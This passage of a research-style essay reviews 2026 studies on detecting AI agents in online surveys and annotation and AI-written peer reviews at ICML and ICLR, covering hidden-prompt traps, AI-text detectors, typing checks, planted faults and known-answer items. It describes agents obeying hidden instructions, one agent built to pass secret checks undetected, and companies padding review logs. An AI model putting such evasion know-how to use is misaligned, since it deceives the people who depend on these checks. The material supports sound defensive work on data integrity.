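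Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide a better baseline because they also tested 211 people in person. They used five checks, including typing rhythm, instructions that only software could see, and questions that are much easier for a model than for a person. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one check. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate. Some of the failures may come from people who pasted text or looked things up.

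Cost may be limiting the use of agents to complete surveys, but probably not for long. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a survey that paid £0.75. Three used only free software on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost no more than the electricity. These free agents typically took five to ten minutes, which was closer to human timing than the commercial agents were. However, their written answers were easier to recognize as AI-generated, and they always obeyed one kind of hidden instruction. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine.

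These studies concern surveys, and this behaviour may be more or less common in preference annotation. Annotation projects often pay for far more hours than a five-minute survey, so annotators have more to gain from automating the work. But the projects also give organisers more time to notice a pattern.

### AI-written peer reviews

Expert reviewers use language models too, even when they have agreed not to. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 submissions, banned some reviewers from using them at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. No reviewer who asked for the permissive rule was given the ban.

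Three ways of measuring violations of the ban produced very different results. The first was a trap in which the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports the other two measures, an anonymous survey and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

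| Measure | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appeared in the review | About 1.5% of reviews |
| The reviewer admitted using a model | 22.5% of reviewers surveyed |
| Pangram did not classify the review as fully human-written | About 48% of reviews |

The trap gives a minimum rate of AI use, because it catches few reviewers other than those who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its output. The organisers calculated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that it would wrongly flag even one review. Pangram's figure covers any mixture of human and AI text, including reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. The survey probably underestimates the true rate, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule, and the organisers had excluded those they caught.

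Pangram's maker estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, warn that this figure probably includes reviews that people and models wrote together. They tested detectors on reviews of known origin. Pangram recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews, and a rival, GPTZero, 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, although they may have been in its training data. But it labelled as "AI" 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished.

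That error rate is low enough to estimate roughly how common AI reviews are, but too high to justify punishing individual reviewers. Suppose 1,000 reviews include 100 that a model wrote, 500 that a person wrote and a model polished, and 400 with no AI involvement. Pangram would flag about 98 of the model-written reviews and 16 of the polished ones, so about one in seven accusations based on its flags would be false.

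Another approach is to examine a review's content. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) use the fact that different models tend to make the same points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones. Their detector caught 76% of AI-written reviews with one false alarm per 1,000 human-written ones, compared with 61% for the best other detector they tested.

A well-argued review is no longer good evidence that a person did the reasoning, because AI-written reviews can be good too. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure tried. At ICML, random assignment to one rule or the other made almost no difference to papers' scores or acceptance. An organiser who only wants accurate judgments might reasonably use the model openly. But if the organiser wants a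 person to catch an AI's mistakes, a reviewer who passes on another model's opinion defeats the purpose, particularly where both models miss the same mistakes.

Length still seems to impress readers. Kim and colleagues found that papers under the permissive rule got reviews about 7% longer, and the conference's area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. In comparisons of reviews of the same paper, the permissive group's were again longer but rated no better.

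### When the organisation fakes the oversight

Organizations, like evaluators, can also gain from false effort signals. A company that has to show a regulator that people check its AI usually controls the review page and how review time is measured and logged. It could disable the "approve" button for 60 seconds, and its records would then contain no review shorter than a minute, even if nobody read anything. An agency that bills by the hour earns more when reviews take longer.

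Comparing logged minutes with staff hours would expose invented reviews but not this kind of padding, because the reviewers do sit there for the minute they log. A client or regulator could test the reviewers by planting faults that the agency doesn't know about. Suppose the agency says its reviewers catch 70% of a certain kind of fault, and the client hides 40 such faults in a month's work. If the claim is true, the chance that reviewers catch fewer than 20 is under 1%. The client should choose the faults and keep the answer key, since an agency that plants its own can choose obvious ones.

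### Which defences hold up?

Keeping the checks secret helps a lot. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could complete their survey without detection. The six agents whose designers knew nothing about the checks failed every time. The one whose designer had full access to them was never caught, though it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. But the checks can leak, so organisers need to change them regularly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys, and posts selling Mechanical Turk accounts. Secret checks are also unfair if they cost people money, because people can't contest a rule they haven't been told about.

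Faking a signal is less rewarding if it is used only to decide whom to check. A guesser who waits before answering avoids extra scrutiny but doesn't earn a bonus, and random checks can still catch them. Suppose an organiser gives ten known-answer items each month to everyone who works unusually fast and to a random quarter of the others, and removes anyone who gets fewer than seven right. A guesser who waits would have about a 21% chance of being removed each month and a 75% chance over six months. Over the same six months, the organiser would also lose about 7% of careful annotators who are right 85% of the time. Allowing one retake after a failed test would cut that loss to under 1% and still remove about two thirds of the guessers.

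A new weakness of known-answer items is that someone who copies a model's answers will pass any item the model gets right. Organisers can include items that current models get wrong and competent people get right, which are also the cases where human oversight is most valuable. Such items are hard to find, though, and each new model may solve some of them.

Records of whether an evaluator reached the decisive evidence are more informative than review time, but some are easy to fake. Opening a source takes one click, whereas designing a test that exposes a bug requires much of the thinking that the organiser wants. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur told workers to cheat cleverly at an image-tagging task, many still produced acceptable tags. They suggest that cheating convincingly may have been harder than doing the task. An AI agent can run tests too, so a record of a test is better evidence that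 the check was done than that a person did it.

### Costs in privacy and trust

The best single check in Zhang and colleagues' study was typing behaviour, which flagged 37% of Mechanical Turk respondents and none of the people tested in person. This check requires software that records how people type. Xu and Malkin also recorded what participants copied and pasted, which could include private text from elsewhere, and told them about the recording in the consent form. Rzeszotarski and Kittur let workers choose whether to upload their logs, partly because such scripts can send sensitive data without the user noticing. Voluntary logs are of little use for catching people who are trying to hide something, however, because they can choose not to upload them.

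Traps can also damage trust. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer linked to each had broken the ban, and some of those papers already had a full set of reviews. The organisers also removed the reviews that broke the ban, so area chairs may have had to find new reviewers for other papers. *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, an article in The Transmitter, quotes a critic who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and thinks people blame reviewers too much for the wider problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support".

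Many of the reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use blamed too many papers, too little time or unclear rules. Stricter monitoring might deter some of them, but it wouldn't give them more time to read.
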